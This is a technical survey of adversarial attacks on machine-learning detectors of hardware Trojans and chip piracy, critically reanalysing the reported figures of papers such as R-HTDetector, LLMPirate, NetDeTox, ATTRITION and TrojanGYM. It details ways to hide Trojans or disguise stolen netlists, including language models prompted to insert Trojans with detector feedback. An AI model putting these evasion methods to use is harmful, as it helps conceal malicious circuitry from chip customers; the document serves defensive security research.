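Attacks on Trojan detectors allow the attacker the smallest changes. Nozawa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Hardware-Trojan Detection at Gate-Level Netlists*, replace a few of the Trojan's gates with equivalent ones and leave the rest of the circuit unchanged. They reason that designers would notice changes to the host circuit, which they had carefully sized and timed. The Trojan usually sits away from the slowest path, so a little extra delay in the Trojan doesn't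 slow the chip.

Their attacker is a vendor that has access to the same detector as its customers and can see the detector's raw output. The detector is a neural network that labels each wire, or net, as Trojan or normal. Its input is 51 numbers per net, such as the number of flip-flops (one-bit memory cells) within five levels and the distance to the nearest multiplexer (a gate that selects between signals). Inserting one gate can change these numbers for many nets at once.

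Nozawa and colleagues use two measures to choose their edits. The Trojan-net concealment degree (TCD) is the detector's average loss over the Trojan nets. If $E_t$ is the set of Trojan nets and $f(e)$ is the probability that the detector gives to net $e$ being part of a Trojan, then

$$\text{TCD} = -\frac{1}{|E_t|}\sum_{e \in E_t} \log f(e)$$

A net that the detector is 90% sure about contributes 0.11 to the sum, and one that it considers only 10% likely contributes 2.30. A higher TCD therefore means a better-hidden Trojan. The modification evaluating value (MEV) adds the cost:

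$$\text{MEV} = -\text{TCD} + \lambda_1 m_1 + \lambda_2 m_2$$

Here $m_1$ is the number of added gates and $m_2$ is the number of added logic levels, which approximates the extra delay. The attacker wants a low MEV. Nozawa and colleagues set both weights to 1 and allowed three edits. In each round, they tried six kinds of replacement on every Trojan gate they had not yet changed and kept the edit with the lowest MEV. The replacements included splitting a four-input OR into three two-input ORs and inserting a pair of inverters.

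| Circuit | Trojan nets caught before | After three edits | Fall in points | Added gates | Added levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS232-T1000 | 94.44% | 64.29% | 30.15 | 6 | 1 |
| RS232-T1200 | 97.06% | 75.00% | 22.06 | 6 | 1 |
| RS232-T1300 | 100% | 74.29% | 25.71 | 6 | 3 |

All three circuits are versions of the same serial-port controller. On the first, an attacker who ignored overhead in the last round could have lowered the detection rate to 54.76%, still adding six gates but three levels instead of one. Every edit adds two gates, so the gate term never affects the choice within a round, and in practice the MEV limits only delay.

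The weights also make each edit appear to leave the attacker worse off. On RS232-T1000, the MEV is −0.24 for the unmodified Trojan and 4.29 after the three edits, so an attacker who wanted the lowest MEV would change nothing. An attacker can use the measure to rank edits of similar size, but with these weights can't use it to decide whether to edit at all.

The detector also still flags much of the Trojan after its detection rate falls by 30 points. It flags 34 of the Trojan's 36 nets before the six gates are added, and 27 of 42 afterwards. A customer who saw 27 warnings in one small part of a block would probably investigate.

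Nozawa and colleagues acknowledge that synthesis might remove the added gates, since a pair of inverters does nothing useful, but note that an attacker can make the edits after synthesis, at a late design stage. The vendor's tools would then leave the edits in place, but a customer who runs synthesis again before the check could still remove them.

### Training against small edits

Hasegawa, Hidano and colleagues (2022), in *R-HTDetector*, extend the attack and train a detector to resist it. Their attacker has 16 kinds of replacement and makes up to five edits. There are no cost terms, so the number of edits is the whole budget. The attacker minimises

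$$\text{TCD}_\alpha = -\frac{1}{|E_t|}\sum_{e \in E_t} |\log f(e)|^\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is the earlier TCD with its sign reversed. Hasegawa and colleagues also use $\alpha = 2$ and a version that considers only the most conspicuous Trojan net. They label that version $\alpha = \infty$, although the formula's limit would select the best-hidden net instead.

The defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the program takes a tenth of the Trojan nets in the current batch, edits the circuit to hide each one separately, and adds the results to the training data with the label "Trojan". The researchers compared this detector with an ordinary one on 14 TrustHub circuits and on 15 circuits from another collection, TRIT-TC, whose Trojans have only four to nine nets each.

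| Average rate | TrustHub, ordinary | TrustHub, R-HTDetector | TRIT-TC, ordinary | TRIT-TC, R-HTDetector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan nets caught, no attack | 75.2% | 83.5% | 79.2% | 94.9% |
| Trojan nets caught, α = 1 | 42.2% | 78.3% | 32.8% | 74.4% |
| Trojan nets caught, α = 2 | 44.8% | 79.5% | 32.6% | 74.4% |
| Trojan nets caught, most conspicuous net | 50.2% | 85.6% | 32.3% | 79.8% |
| Normal nets passed, no attack | 96.8% | 94.6% | 95.9% | 85.3% |

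The training recovers most of the lost detection but causes more false alarms. The increase is small on TrustHub. On one TRIT-TC circuit, c3540-T001, whose Trojan has just six nets, the ordinary detector wrongly flags about four of the 1,185 normal nets, while R-HTDetector wrongly flags about 420.

Hasegawa and colleagues also claim to prove that the trained detector identifies every adversarial example that the attack can generate, for any $\alpha$.

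1. Each kind of edit pushes a given feature in one direction only.
2. Edits aimed at a single net push its features at least as far as edits aimed at the whole Trojan. If $x$ is the net's original feature vector and $x^{adv}$ the result of the single-net attack, every weaker attack gives a vector inside the box that has these two points at opposite corners.
3. A detector that is "well-trained" on both corners labels everything in the box as Trojan, provided the box contains no normal training examples.

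The third step assumes something about the detector that ordinary training doesn't guarantee. Suppose a net has two features with values (4, 2) before the attack and (2, 4) after it. A detector that reports a Trojan whenever the two values differ by more than 1 correctly flags the net in both cases, but would miss it at (3, 3), halfway between them. The second step is also doubtful because the attack picks edits greedily, one at a time, and may not find the best combination for a net.

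R-HTDetector missed between 14% and 26% of the Trojan nets in the attacked circuits, which contradicts the theorem's conclusion. But it had already missed 16.5% in the original TrustHub circuits, so even before the attack it wasn't well-trained in the sense the theorem requires.

The attack in these tests may also have been weaker than it looks. Hasegawa and colleagues write in one place that the attacker tunes the edits against the ordinary detector, and in another that each detector faces edits tuned against itself. The percentages suggest that both detectors faced the same edits, tuned against the ordinary one. For the circuit s35932-T100, both detectors' percentages fit the same totals of 26, 24 and 25 Trojan nets under the three attacks, and separate attacks would probably have added different numbers of gates. If the edits were the same, the results show that R-HTDetector resists edits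 designed to fool a different model, and an attacker who tuned the edits against R-HTDetector itself might do better.

Graph-based detectors seem to tolerate small edits better than detectors that use hand-chosen features. *Robust Hardware Trojan Detection* (2024) reports that gate modification reduced recall by 52.35% on average for a conventional detector and by 7.29% for a graph-learning one. This is probably because features such as the distance to the nearest multiplexer change abruptly when an attacker inserts a gate, whereas a GNN combines information from many neighbours. The comparison would be biased towards the graph model if the edits had been chosen to fool the conventional one. It also covers only small edits, and AttackGNN's larger rewrites defeat GNNs.

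### Replacing every gate

Someone pirating a circuit has to change more than six gates, because the piracy detection tool compares the whole stolen circuit with the original. *LLMPirate* (Gohil, DeLorenzo et al., 2025) uses language models to replace gates throughout a netlist. The models were poor at rewriting circuits directly. For example, GPT-3.5 turned an OR gate in Verilog into a circuit that computes AND. Whole netlists were also too long to fit in the models' input.

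LLMPirate therefore prompts the language model to replace one type of gate at a time. The prompt gives the gate as a formula, such as c = OR(a, b), and lists the operators allowed in the replacement. A program then checks the syntax, the operators and the output for every possible input. The model gets up to five attempts, with an explanation of each error. A script then applies the correct replacements across the netlist, using only NANDs, only NORs, AND with NOT, OR with NOT, or a random mixture. The random mixture evaded detection most often.

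The language model never receives the circuit as input. An engineer could take the same replacements from a textbook, so the attack requires little skill and no access to an advanced model.

Gohil and colleagues tested eight language models on the open-source Ibex processor and on the 31 small netlists used against GNN4IP, a target of AttackGNN. Three of their four detection tools come from software plagiarism detection.

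| Tool | What it compares | Score that counts as piracy | Netlists disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN4IP | Vectors computed from the circuit graphs | Above 0, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 32 of 32 |
| MOSS | Hashed fragments of the text | Above 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 32 of 32 |
| JPlag | Long matching runs of tokens | Above 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 32 of 32 |
| SIM | Blocks of tokens found in both files | Above 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 26 of 32 |

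According to the abstract, the attack succeeded on every circuit against every tool, but six netlists did not evade SIM. JPlag and SIM don't support Verilog, so they treated the netlists as plain text. The counts are also based on the best result for each netlist across all language models and replacement strategies.

With seven of the eight language models, LLMPirate made GNN4IP label a copy of the Ibex processor as not pirated. This goes further than AttackGNN's processor experiment, which produced only false alarms between unrelated designs. GNN4IP labelled every copy of two larger designs, with about 158,000 and 193,000 gates, as pirated. But it also gave the two originals a similarity of 0.97, although one is a processor and the other a GPS module, so its labels on large netlists are little evidence of whether a design was copied.

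Gohil and colleagues estimate that their successful copies have about 50% more gates and a 20% longer critical path, the slowest route through the circuit. They count gates rather than measure area or time because their attacker has no synthesis library. Both figures are averages weighted by circuit size, and one circuit, Ibex, accounts for more than half the weight.

The figures are surprisingly low for this method. With the permitted operators, replacing an AND, OR, NAND, NOR, XOR or XNOR gate takes at least two gates in series, so a circuit made only of these types should at least double in gate count and path length. The averages could be this low if many copies left some gate types unchanged, which can happen when a weaker language model finds no correct replacement. Overhead was highest for the c499 netlists, which contain many XOR gates, and building an XOR takes at least four NANDs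 or five NORs.

### Rewriting one region at a time

NetDeTox tries to lower these costs by rewriting small regions. In each round, its reinforcement-learning agent sorts the gates into as many as 24 groups with similar features and draws 20 candidates. A language model then picks five of them, one of 20 permitted mixtures of gate types, and a radius of up to 20 logic levels around each gate. The synthesis tool ABC rewrites the regions, and the agent receives the reward

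$$R = 1.5\,\Delta\text{Security} - 0.5\,\Delta\text{Area}$$

where $\Delta\text{Security}$ is the fall in the detector's score and $\Delta\text{Area}$ is the growth in area.

The reward therefore penalizes added area but doesn't cap it. If the formula measures both changes as fractions, a fall in similarity from 1 to −1 adds 3 points, enough to offset the penalty for a circuit seven times its original size. The reward also keeps rising as the score falls below 0, where GNN4IP already reports no piracy. Wang and colleagues note that NetDeTox pushes almost all designs towards −1. A pirate would do better to stop at the threshold and use the remaining effort to reduce the area.

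NetDeTox evaded GNN4IP in 168 of 186 combinations of netlist and language model, but its area overhead varies widely. The table shows averages of the paper's figures, taken across all six language models for NetDeTox. OMLA and GNN-RE, which thieves can use, are included here only for their overheads.

| Target and circuits | AttackGNN, average extra area | NetDeTox, average extra area | NetDeTox, range |
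|---|---|---|---|
| GNN4IP, 10 versions of c432 | 103% | 97% | 8% to 229% |
| GNN4IP, 9 versions of c499 | 86% | 88% | −8% to 164% |
| GNN4IP, 12 versions of c880 | 11% | −2% | −27% to 6% |
| OMLA, 4 circuits | 83% | 55% | 9% to 144% |
| GNN-RE, 24 circuits | 71% | 19% | −3% to 93% |

On c432 and c499, NetDeTox and AttackGNN added about the same overhead, with NetDeTox adding more in 56 of 114 combinations. Nearly all of NetDeTox's reduction in overhead comes from c880, where AttackGNN's overhead was already low.

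Wang and colleagues report that area fell in "41.9% of all cases", but their table shows a reduction in only 47 of the 186 combinations, or 25%. The 41.9% figure matches the share of netlists that shrank with at least one language model (13 of 31), and 12 of those 13 are versions of c880. The survey by Knechtel and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on NetDeTox, repeats that the method often reduces area, without mentioning that nearly all the netlists that shrank are versions of one circuit.

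The NetDeTox abstract also reports a saving of 25.44% over AttackGNN on GNN4IP. This is the difference in percentage points between the area AttackGNN adds on average (62.4%) and the area NetDeTox adds with DeepSeek-V3 (37.0%), the lowest of the six language models. Averaged over all six models, NetDeTox adds 56.2%, and with GPT-5 it adds 75.1%, more than AttackGNN.

Wang and colleagues argue that larger circuits offer more opportunities to save area, and the GNN-RE results support this. NetDeTox's average area overhead falls from 33% for the 4-bit circuits to 11% for the 32-bit ones, while AttackGNN's rises from 66% to 79%. The c880 netlists are also mostly larger than the others used with GNN4IP, but they have fewer than 800 gates, and AttackGNN's low overhead on them suggests that the type of circuit matters too.

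A netlist can shrink by 27% only if the original was far from optimal. Ordinary synthesis might have found the same saving without any attack, so a fair test would optimise the original first. The researchers also measured area by passing each netlist through Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool. If Yosys simplified the logic, the circuit they measured differed slightly from the one GNN4IP had scored.

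The comparison with LLMPirate is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that LLMPirate adds more than 200% extra gates, four times the estimate in the LLMPirate paper. NetDeTox increases the gate count by an average of 81% to 138%, depending on the language model, so if the LLMPirate paper's estimate is right, LLMPirate adds fewer gates than NetDeTox. The reductions of 9.91% and 27.38% that Wang and colleagues also quote are the best single results for two of the models.

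NetDeTox's evaluation also leaves out delay and power. The full adder's nine-NAND version needs no more transistors than the original but has twice as many gates on its longest path, so a pirate who saved area this way might have to sell a slower chip.

### What a pirate or a vendor could afford

For a pirate, the limit depends on how many chips it plans to sell. Suppose the theft saves a design cost $D$, the pirate sells $N$ chips, the silicon for each costs $s$, and the stolen block fills a fraction $q$ of the chip. If cost rises in proportion to area, the pirate still gains as long as the block's extra area, as a fraction of its original size, stays below

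$$\frac{D}{q N s}$$

If a pirate saves $10 million by copying a whole chip ($q = 1$) and the silicon costs $2 per chip, the pirate can afford 50% extra area on 10 million chips, but only 5% on 100 million. For the same savings, these limits are ten times higher if the stolen block fills a tenth of the chip. The pirate has less room to reduce speed, because a single slow block can lower the clock rate of everything connected to it.

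A reasonable threat model for copying a mass-market chip might allow about 10% extra area and almost no loss of speed. For a small block inside a larger chip, 50% or even 100% extra area could be acceptable. The choice of limits greatly affects the results of attacks on GNN4IP.

| Limit on extra area | AttackGNN within the limit | NetDeTox within the limit, all combinations | NetDeTox within the limit, cheapest language model per netlist |
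|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 of 31 | 75 of 186 | 15 of 31 |
| 50% | 13 of 31 | 90 of 186 | 22 of 31 |
| 100% | 25 of 31 | 145 of 186 | 31 of 31 |

The NetDeTox counts are upper limits on its success, because they may include some of the 18 combinations that failed to evade detection. A pirate can try several language models and keep the working copy with the lowest overhead, so the last column is the most relevant. At a limit of 10%, 12 of the 15 netlists in that column are versions of c880.

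Total area rarely limits a Trojan inserter. Six extra gates are about 2% of a small serial-port controller, and industrial chips are much larger, often with hundreds of thousands to millions of nets, as Popryho and colleagues note. A customer who buys a block can judge its size only against the specification and competing products. A rogue employee or a foundry has less freedom to add gates because the design's owner knows how large the original was.

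A Trojan inserter faces tighter limits on the Trojan itself. Each added gate is another the detector might flag, and a payload on a critical path can slow the chip. A budget of perhaps a dozen extra gates, with no increase in the delay of the slowest path, would suit this attacker better than a percentage of the block's area.

Success should then mean that the detector flags no Trojan nets, or so few that they can't be picked out from the false alarms. Hasegawa and colleagues' attack hid every Trojan net from the ordinary detector in three of the 15 TRIT-TC circuits when it targeted the most conspicuous net. With either of the other measures, it did so in one circuit. It never hid every Trojan net in the 14 TrustHub circuits, where the Trojans are larger, or against R-HTDetector.

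## Attackers who design the Trojan around the detector

AttackGNN and the gate edits by Nozawa and colleagues both start from a finished Trojan and look for other gates that do the same job. An outside vendor can also build a different Trojan by making the trigger wait for another input, leaking a key instead of stopping the chip, or moving the malicious logic to another part of the block. The customer has never seen a clean version of the block, so the vendor doesn't have to reproduce any particular circuit. The Trojan only has to do the intended harm, and the block has to pass the customer's tests.

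A vendor that designs the Trojan around the detector has many more circuits to choose from than one that can only rewrite a given Trojan. For example, if the trigger fires when four particular wires all take unusual values, a circuit with 1,000 suitable wires has about 41 billion possible sets of four. The vendor can also vary the payload and rewrite the gates for each set.

Many of these Trojans would be useless, for example because the four wires can never take those values together. Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, sets four conditions for a Trojan to work in practice. It must behave as its designer specified, the attacker must be able to trigger real harm, nothing about the block may alert the customer, and the malicious logic must survive synthesis.

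### The assumption of random insertion

Researchers have usually tested detection methods on Trojans with randomly chosen triggers. In *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits*, Shakya, He and colleagues (2017) describe how they made such Trojans for netlists in the TrustHub collection. They simulated a circuit with random inputs, listed its rare nets (wires that almost always carry the same value), and picked a few at random to form the trigger.

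Gohil, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *ATTRITION*, object that a real attacker would pick the combination that the defender is least likely to test. Their attacker is a foundry that recovers the netlist from the layout and has room for a few extra gates. It knows what kind of test the design house will run on the finished chips, but not the exact test inputs. The attack has four steps:

1. Simulate the circuit and list its rare nets.
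2. Use a solver to find which pairs of rare nets are compatible, meaning that some input gives both of them their rare values.
3. Build many sets of compatible nets by adding nets in random order. Each set approximates what a single test input could activate at once.
4. Train a reinforcement-learning agent to choose four nets. The agent earns 500 points if the four are compatible but never appear together in one of the sets, and loses 1,000 points whenever it picks an incompatible net.

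Gohil and colleagues tried 100 Trojans of each kind on eight designs, the largest with about 193,000 gates. The defender used either logic tests, meant to trigger the Trojan and expose a wrong output, or side-channel tests, meant to detect the extra switching activity a Trojan causes. TARMAC was the best logic test and MaxSense the best side-channel test.

| Test | Designs | Random Trojans that evaded it | ATTRITION's Trojans that evaded it |
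|---|---|---|---|
| TARMAC | 8 | 14% | 75% |
| All the logic tests together | 8 | 14% | 64% |
| MaxSense, with a 10% detection threshold | 8 | 45% | 83% |
| TGRL, on c6288 | 1 | 21% | 48% |
| TGRL, on c7552 | 1 | 21% | 64% |

The headline figures are much larger than these differences. Gohil and colleagues report a 47-fold improvement against TARMAC, which is an average of eight ratios. On six of the designs, at most 2% of the random Trojans evaded TARMAC, and dividing by such small numbers produces large ratios. The average evasion rates differ by a factor of about five. Against MaxSense, they report a 211-fold reduction in how much the Trojan disturbs the chip's switching activity. Nearly all of that comes from the AES circuit, where the ratio is 1,668. The other seven ratios average 2.9, and on the two processors the random Trojans were harder to detect.

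The criticism of random insertion still holds, and an attacker doesn't need reinforcement learning to exploit it. When Gohil and colleagues removed the agent and discarded random triggers that appeared in one of the sets, 50% of the remaining Trojans evaded TARMAC. Choosing triggers to evade a different test, the commercial tool Synopsys TestMAX, didn't help against TARMAC, which only 13% of those Trojans evaded.

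Gohil and colleagues say that their method escapes the usual cycle of attacks and defences because it doesn't depend on particular test inputs. But TARMAC also works from sets of compatible rare nets, so the third step is in effect practice against TARMAC's method. On the three largest designs, the agent always started from the same rare net, the one that appeared in the fewest sets. A defender could find that net by the same count and write extra tests for it.

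Of the eight methods, only TGRL uses machine learning, and it does so to generate test inputs rather than to classify circuits. Gohil and colleagues had TGRL's test inputs for four designs, but the inputs for two didn't match the circuits, so the table has only two TGRL results. A classifier such as TrojanSAINT analyzes the netlist without running any tests, so a trigger that tests can't activate has no particular advantage against it. ATTRITION is relevant to learned detectors mainly because those detectors are trained and tested on the same kinds of benchmark.

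The attack meets a high standard for harm. A solver confirmed that every trigger could fire. Gohil and colleagues also simulated two complete Trojans on the mor1kx processor, both of which a short program could set off. One gave the program supervisor privileges, and the other put the processor in an endless loop.

Haider, Jin and van Dijk (2016) had already blamed narrow testing for defeats like FANCI's, because FANCI and a second method, VeriTrust, had each caught every Trojan in the TrustHub benchmark. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2024) introduces a harder benchmark by restructuring the host circuits, which makes some infected circuits look almost the same as clean ones to a detector, though it still inserts the Trojans at random.

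### TrojanGYM and the retrained detector

Language models have made it easy to design new Trojans for a particular block. *Unleashing GHOST* (Badawy, 2024) used three such models to insert Trojans into the RTL of a small memory (SRAM), an AES encryption circuit and a serial port (UART). Every Trojan that could be synthesised evaded a learned detector, although the Trojans were designed without feedback from it.

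TrojanGYM, released in January 2026, uses the same three designs but adds feedback from the detector. Its developers first needed a better detector because the original GNN4TJ caught none of 14 designs made with GHOST, and on the five AES designs it ran for more than four hours without returning a result. In the AttackGNN tests, the published GNN4TJ model had labelled every design as infected, so evading it would prove little.

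The replacement, Robust-GNN4TJ, has a simpler parser and far more training data. The developers used GHOST to insert four types of Trojan into each of 884 clean designs, which gave 3,536 infected designs. A single model trained on all of them still caught none of the 14. They then trained one model for each type of Trojan and counted a design as infected if any of the four models flagged it, which caught seven of the 14. The published figure of 60% is six caught out of ten, because it leaves out the four Trojans that change what the host computes, which were the hardest to recognise.

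The ensemble flags a clean design if even one of its models is mistaken, but the published results don't include its false-alarm rate. If each model wrongly flagged 10% of clean designs, and the mistakes were independent, the ensemble would wrongly flag 34%.

In the attack, a language model inserts a Trojan, a program checks the syntax, and the ensemble scores the design. If the ensemble detects the Trojan, the language model receives the scores and tries again, for up to four attempts. Whether a real vendor would see such scores depends on its access to the customer's tool. The developers tested three language models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and LLaMA 3.3) on three designs with four kinds of harm, for a total of 36 combinations.

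| Intended harm | Evaded on the first attempt | Evaded after feedback | Never evaded | No valid code in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the host's function | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Leak information | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Stop the host working | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Reduce performance | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 12 | 5 | 9 |

The attack succeeded in 22 of 36 combinations of design, type of harm and language model, or 61%. The better-known figure of 83.33% is the share of pairs of design and type of harm, 10 of 12, in which at least one of the three language models succeeded. Knechtel and colleagues quote 83% in their survey without mentioning this way of counting. It's a fair measure for an attacker who can try several language models, but it covers only three designs. The developers also give a maximum of 68.75% and mention a fourth design, a RISC-V processor, but their detailed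 results don't include that design.

A vendor that only wanted to waste power or slow the chip would have succeeded in eight of nine combinations, but one that wanted to disable the chip would have succeeded in only one. The developers explain that logic to reduce performance can sit beside the host and run continuously, whereas stopping the host requires interfering with its control signals, which changes the graph more visibly.

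Nine of the 14 failures reflect the language models' poor Verilog rather than the detector's strength. The developers used GPT-4 because GPT-5 would have refused the task. A competent engineer or a stronger model would make fewer syntax errors, so the detector's results on valid code are more informative. It caught 17 of 27 Trojans (63%) on the first attempt, but only five (19%) when the attacker had up to four attempts. A conventional test uses one version of each Trojan, so it would have reported the 63% rate.

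It's less clear how much the scores helped. If every attempt had the same 37% chance of evading the detector as the first, about 16% of the Trojans would still have been detected after four attempts, which is close to what happened. The share of valid attempts that evaded the detector rose to 44% on the second attempt and 71% on the third, but the 71% comes from only seven designs. A control experiment in which the language model tried again without seeing the scores would settle the question. It would also show whether an attacker who learns only "infected" or "clean" can do as well.

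It is also unclear how many of the Trojans worked. TrojanGYM is meant to run each design through a testbench, a set of simulated inputs with known correct outputs. The detailed results record only syntax errors and the detector's classifications, so they don't show how many triggers fired, how many payloads caused harm, or how thoroughly the tests covered the host's normal behaviour. This matters because a Trojan can evade a detector by being broken. If a language model removes part of the trigger to keep the graph small, the detector may miss the Trojan, but the attacker may no longer be able to use it.

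### What the TrustHub benchmarks contain

TrustHub contains far fewer distinct circuits than benchmarks. Krieg counts 106 benchmarks, half of them versions of either an AES circuit or the RS232 serial-port controller. The benchmarks' names indicate how they are related. In RS232-T1000, RS232 is the host circuit, the first two digits after the T identify the Trojan, the third identifies its position, and the fourth identifies its version.

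The collection is not entirely random, though Gohil and colleagues suggest it is. Shakya and colleagues list 51 Trojans in RTL, 25 in netlists and 12 in layouts. They looked for weak points in each host design and inserted the Trojans by hand. For some netlists, they also chose wires away from the slowest paths to hide the Trojan from timing tests. But they fixed all of these Trojans in advance and did not adapt any of them to a particular learned detector.

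Many of the benchmark Trojans may not work. When Krieg applied the four conditions to 83 benchmarks, only three met them all. Several of the AES Trojans disappear during synthesis, and all the AES versions add files, modules or connections that a customer would probably notice. In most of the netlists he examined, a solver found no input that would fire the trigger. This conflicts with Shakya and colleagues, who say they checked the triggers and supply test patterns for them. Krieg also couldn't confirm that the Trojans in RS232-T1000 to T2000 work, a range that includes all three circuits that Nozawa and colleagues modified.

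A Trojan whose trigger can't fire undermines an evasion experiment. Deleting it leaves the circuit's function unchanged, so a rewriting attack could "hide" the Trojan by removing it and still pass an equivalence check. The benchmarks can also make detection look too easy, since a model may learn to recognise additions that a careful vendor would avoid.

### Sibling circuits in training and testing

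The repeated hosts also cause a problem when researchers split TrustHub into training and test data. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, published in September 2026, measures how large the problem is. It uses 16 netlists built on five hosts, with seven of the netlists built on the serial-port controller. AttackGNN's test of TrojanSAINT used the same mix. Only 340 of the 49,124 gates belong to Trojans.

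The researchers trained two standard classifiers that combine the answers of many decision trees, random forest and XGBoost, on 36 features of each gate. They kept the features, settings and detection threshold the same and changed only how they divided the data between training and testing. In the first version, they mixed all the gates and tested on a random tenth at a time. In the second, they held out one complete netlist, and in the third, every netlist with the same host.

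| Held out of training | Random forest, Trojan gates caught | Random forest, F1 | XGBoost, Trojan gates caught | XGBoost, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random gates | 85% | 0.914 | 94% | 0.946 |
| One netlist | 57% | 0.636 | 73% | 0.732 |
| Every netlist with the same host | 39% | 0.460 | 55% | 0.464 |

In the second version, the training data includes other netlists from the tested circuit's family. In the four families with more than one netlist, all but two of the 46,628 clean gates share a name with a gate in another netlist of the same family. A classifier can therefore learn what the clean host looks like and treat anything else as suspicious. It can't do this when a customer checks a block with an unfamiliar design.

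Part of the fall may come from the classifier having fewer Trojan examples to learn from, since holding out the serial-port family removes only 3% of the gates but 26% of the Trojan gates. Results also varied widely between host circuits. With the whole family held out, random forest caught 7% of the Trojan gates in the serial-port controllers and at least 92% in a circuit called s15850. Both classifiers did worse on each of the five families when it was held out, but five families are too few to estimate the loss on industrial designs.

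The study didn't include GNNs, but they could have the same problem. If siblings stayed in the training data when Lashen and colleagues tested TrojanSAINT, its 78% detection rate corresponds to the middle row of the table, and the rate on a new host could be considerably lower.

### Claimed accuracy against an adaptive attacker

Even the strictest of these tests uses Trojans designed before the detector existed. The protocol study states that its results don't cover attackers who adapt to the detector. A vendor's block may combine a host that the detector has never seen with a Trojan that the vendor chose because the detector misses it.

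An average detection rate is a poor guide to this situation because the attacker needs only one Trojan that works. Suppose a detector catches a share $p$ of infected designs, and the attacker makes $n$ different ones and checks each against a copy of the detector. If the results are independent, the chance that the detector catches all of them is

$$p^n$$

GNN4TJ has a published detection rate of 97%. If each Trojan design had an independent 3% chance of evading the tool, an attacker would have an even chance of finding one that does after about 23 designs, and a 95% chance after 100. Real attempts are not independent, since a detector that catches one counter-based trigger will probably catch others like it. The attacker would therefore have to vary the designs, which is possible for a vendor who can freely choose the trigger, payload and position. The attacker would also need a way to find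 out which designs the detector misses.

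## What the attacker knows and how often it can query the tool

A vendor that can build 100 different Trojans still has to find out which of them the customer's detector misses. How it does this depends on what it knows about the detector and whether it can run it. Published attacks on chip tools assume one of five levels of knowledge:

- With full access, the attacker has the trained model, including its weights, and can run it in private as often as it likes.
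- With knowledge of the method only, the attacker knows what kind of model the detector is and which features it reads, but has neither the weights nor a way to run it.
- With black-box access to scores, the attacker submits circuits and receives numbers, such as a probability of 0.71 that a wire belongs to a Trojan.
- With black-box access to labels, the attacker receives only the verdict, such as "Trojan" or "clean".
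- With no access, the attacker changes the circuit without any feedback from the detector.

These levels don't form a single scale. A vendor may have read the paper on a detector but have no way to query the detector, while a customer of a cloud service can query a detector without knowing how it works. Researchers also use the standard terms differently. Hasegawa and colleagues describe an attacker that can repeatedly obtain a model's probabilities but not its parameters, and call this gray-box access. Wang and colleagues give the NetDeTox attacker almost the same access and call it black-box.

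The table quotes each attacker's stated access and adds what the attack used in practice. The description of PoisonedGNN comes from Gohil and colleagues, who contrast it with AttackGNN.

| Level | Attack | Stated access | What the attack used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | PoisonedGNN | "access to the training data, the training process, and the trained model's parameters" | Control over training |
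| Method only | Malicious vendors in R-HTDetector's opening scenario | Vendors "who know the detection method" | Not tested separately |
| Scores | Gate edits in R-HTDetector | The "probability that a given net is a Trojan net", as often as the attacker asks | Probabilities for all the Trojan nets |
| Scores | NetDeTox | "receiving scores for any netlist provided" | A score after each round of rewriting |
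| Scores | TrojanGYM | "confidence scores of the GNN models that detected the Trojan" | Scores after each failed attempt |
| Scores or labels | AttackGNN | "black-box queries for output scores or labels" | Labels |
| Scores or labels | LLMPirate | "output similarity scores or predicted labels" | Nothing until the netlist was finished |
| No access | Random rewriting by Zhao and Shamsi | No queries | Nothing |

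LLMPirate needs much less access than its threat model allows. Gohil and colleagues' conference slides show the piracy detectors only after the language model has finished. Without the error feedback that the model normally gets, LLMPirate still disguised all 32 netlists well enough to evade GNN4IP, though their average similarity score rose from −0.88 to −0.75. The number of netlists that evaded SIM fell from 26 to 7.

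### Labels instead of scores

Scores help an attacker because they show partial progress. Suppose a detector flags any block that scores above 0.5, and three rewrites of an infected block score 0.88, 0.71 and 0.85. An attacker that sees the scores would continue from the second rewrite. An attacker that sees only labels would get "infected" all three times and have no reason to prefer one rewrite over another.

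AttackGNN nevertheless succeeded against GNN4IP with labels alone, using a reward that depends only on the tool's verdict. This worked because the agent fooled the tool in 89% of the training episodes, which gave it plenty of rewards to learn from. If only one rewrite in 10,000 worked, the agent would usually fail thousands of times before its first reward, and until then it would be guessing.

An attacker learns more per query from tools that label every gate. For TrojanSAINT, Gohil and colleagues compute the reward from the share of gates that the tool labels correctly, which the attacker can do because it knows where it put the Trojan. A single query can return hundreds of labels, and the share that are correct works much like a score. The same is true of GNN-RE and OMLA, since a designer knows what each gate does and what the key is. Wang and colleagues assume that these two tools return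 confidence scores, but they report accuracies, which an attacker could calculate from labels, so NetDeTox may not need the scores.

The gate edits in R-HTDetector depend more heavily on scores, because the attacker ranks edits by the logarithm of each Trojan net's probability. Counting flagged nets instead would be less precise, because an edit that lowered one net's probability from 0.99 to 0.55 would bring that net close to escaping detection without changing the count.

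Hasegawa and colleagues defend their assumption by citing European Commission and OECD guidelines that call for transparent decisions by AI systems. They argue that a detector would have to give reasons for its decisions, and that its probabilities could serve as those reasons. This argument is weak, since a service could explain a decision by listing the suspicious gates, without publishing a probability. But withholding probabilities might not help much, because an explanation that listed the gates and the features that made them suspicious could be more useful to an attacker.

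### About 9,600 queries

Gohil and colleagues give timings from which we can estimate how many queries AttackGNN makes. The agent queries its target once, at the end of each episode, and gets through 13.33 episodes a minute against GNN4IP. If it kept up that rate for the full 12 hours of training, the total would be

$$13.33 \times 60 \times 12 \approx 9{,}600$$

The agent divides these queries among four tools, so each would receive about 2,400. This estimate is rough because the other three tools run at different speeds. Wang and colleagues report that NetDeTox needs as few as 9.16 queries on average against GNN4IP, 272.89 times fewer than AttackGNN. That puts AttackGNN at about 2,500 queries, close to the estimate, and their figures for OMLA and GNN-RE give the same number.

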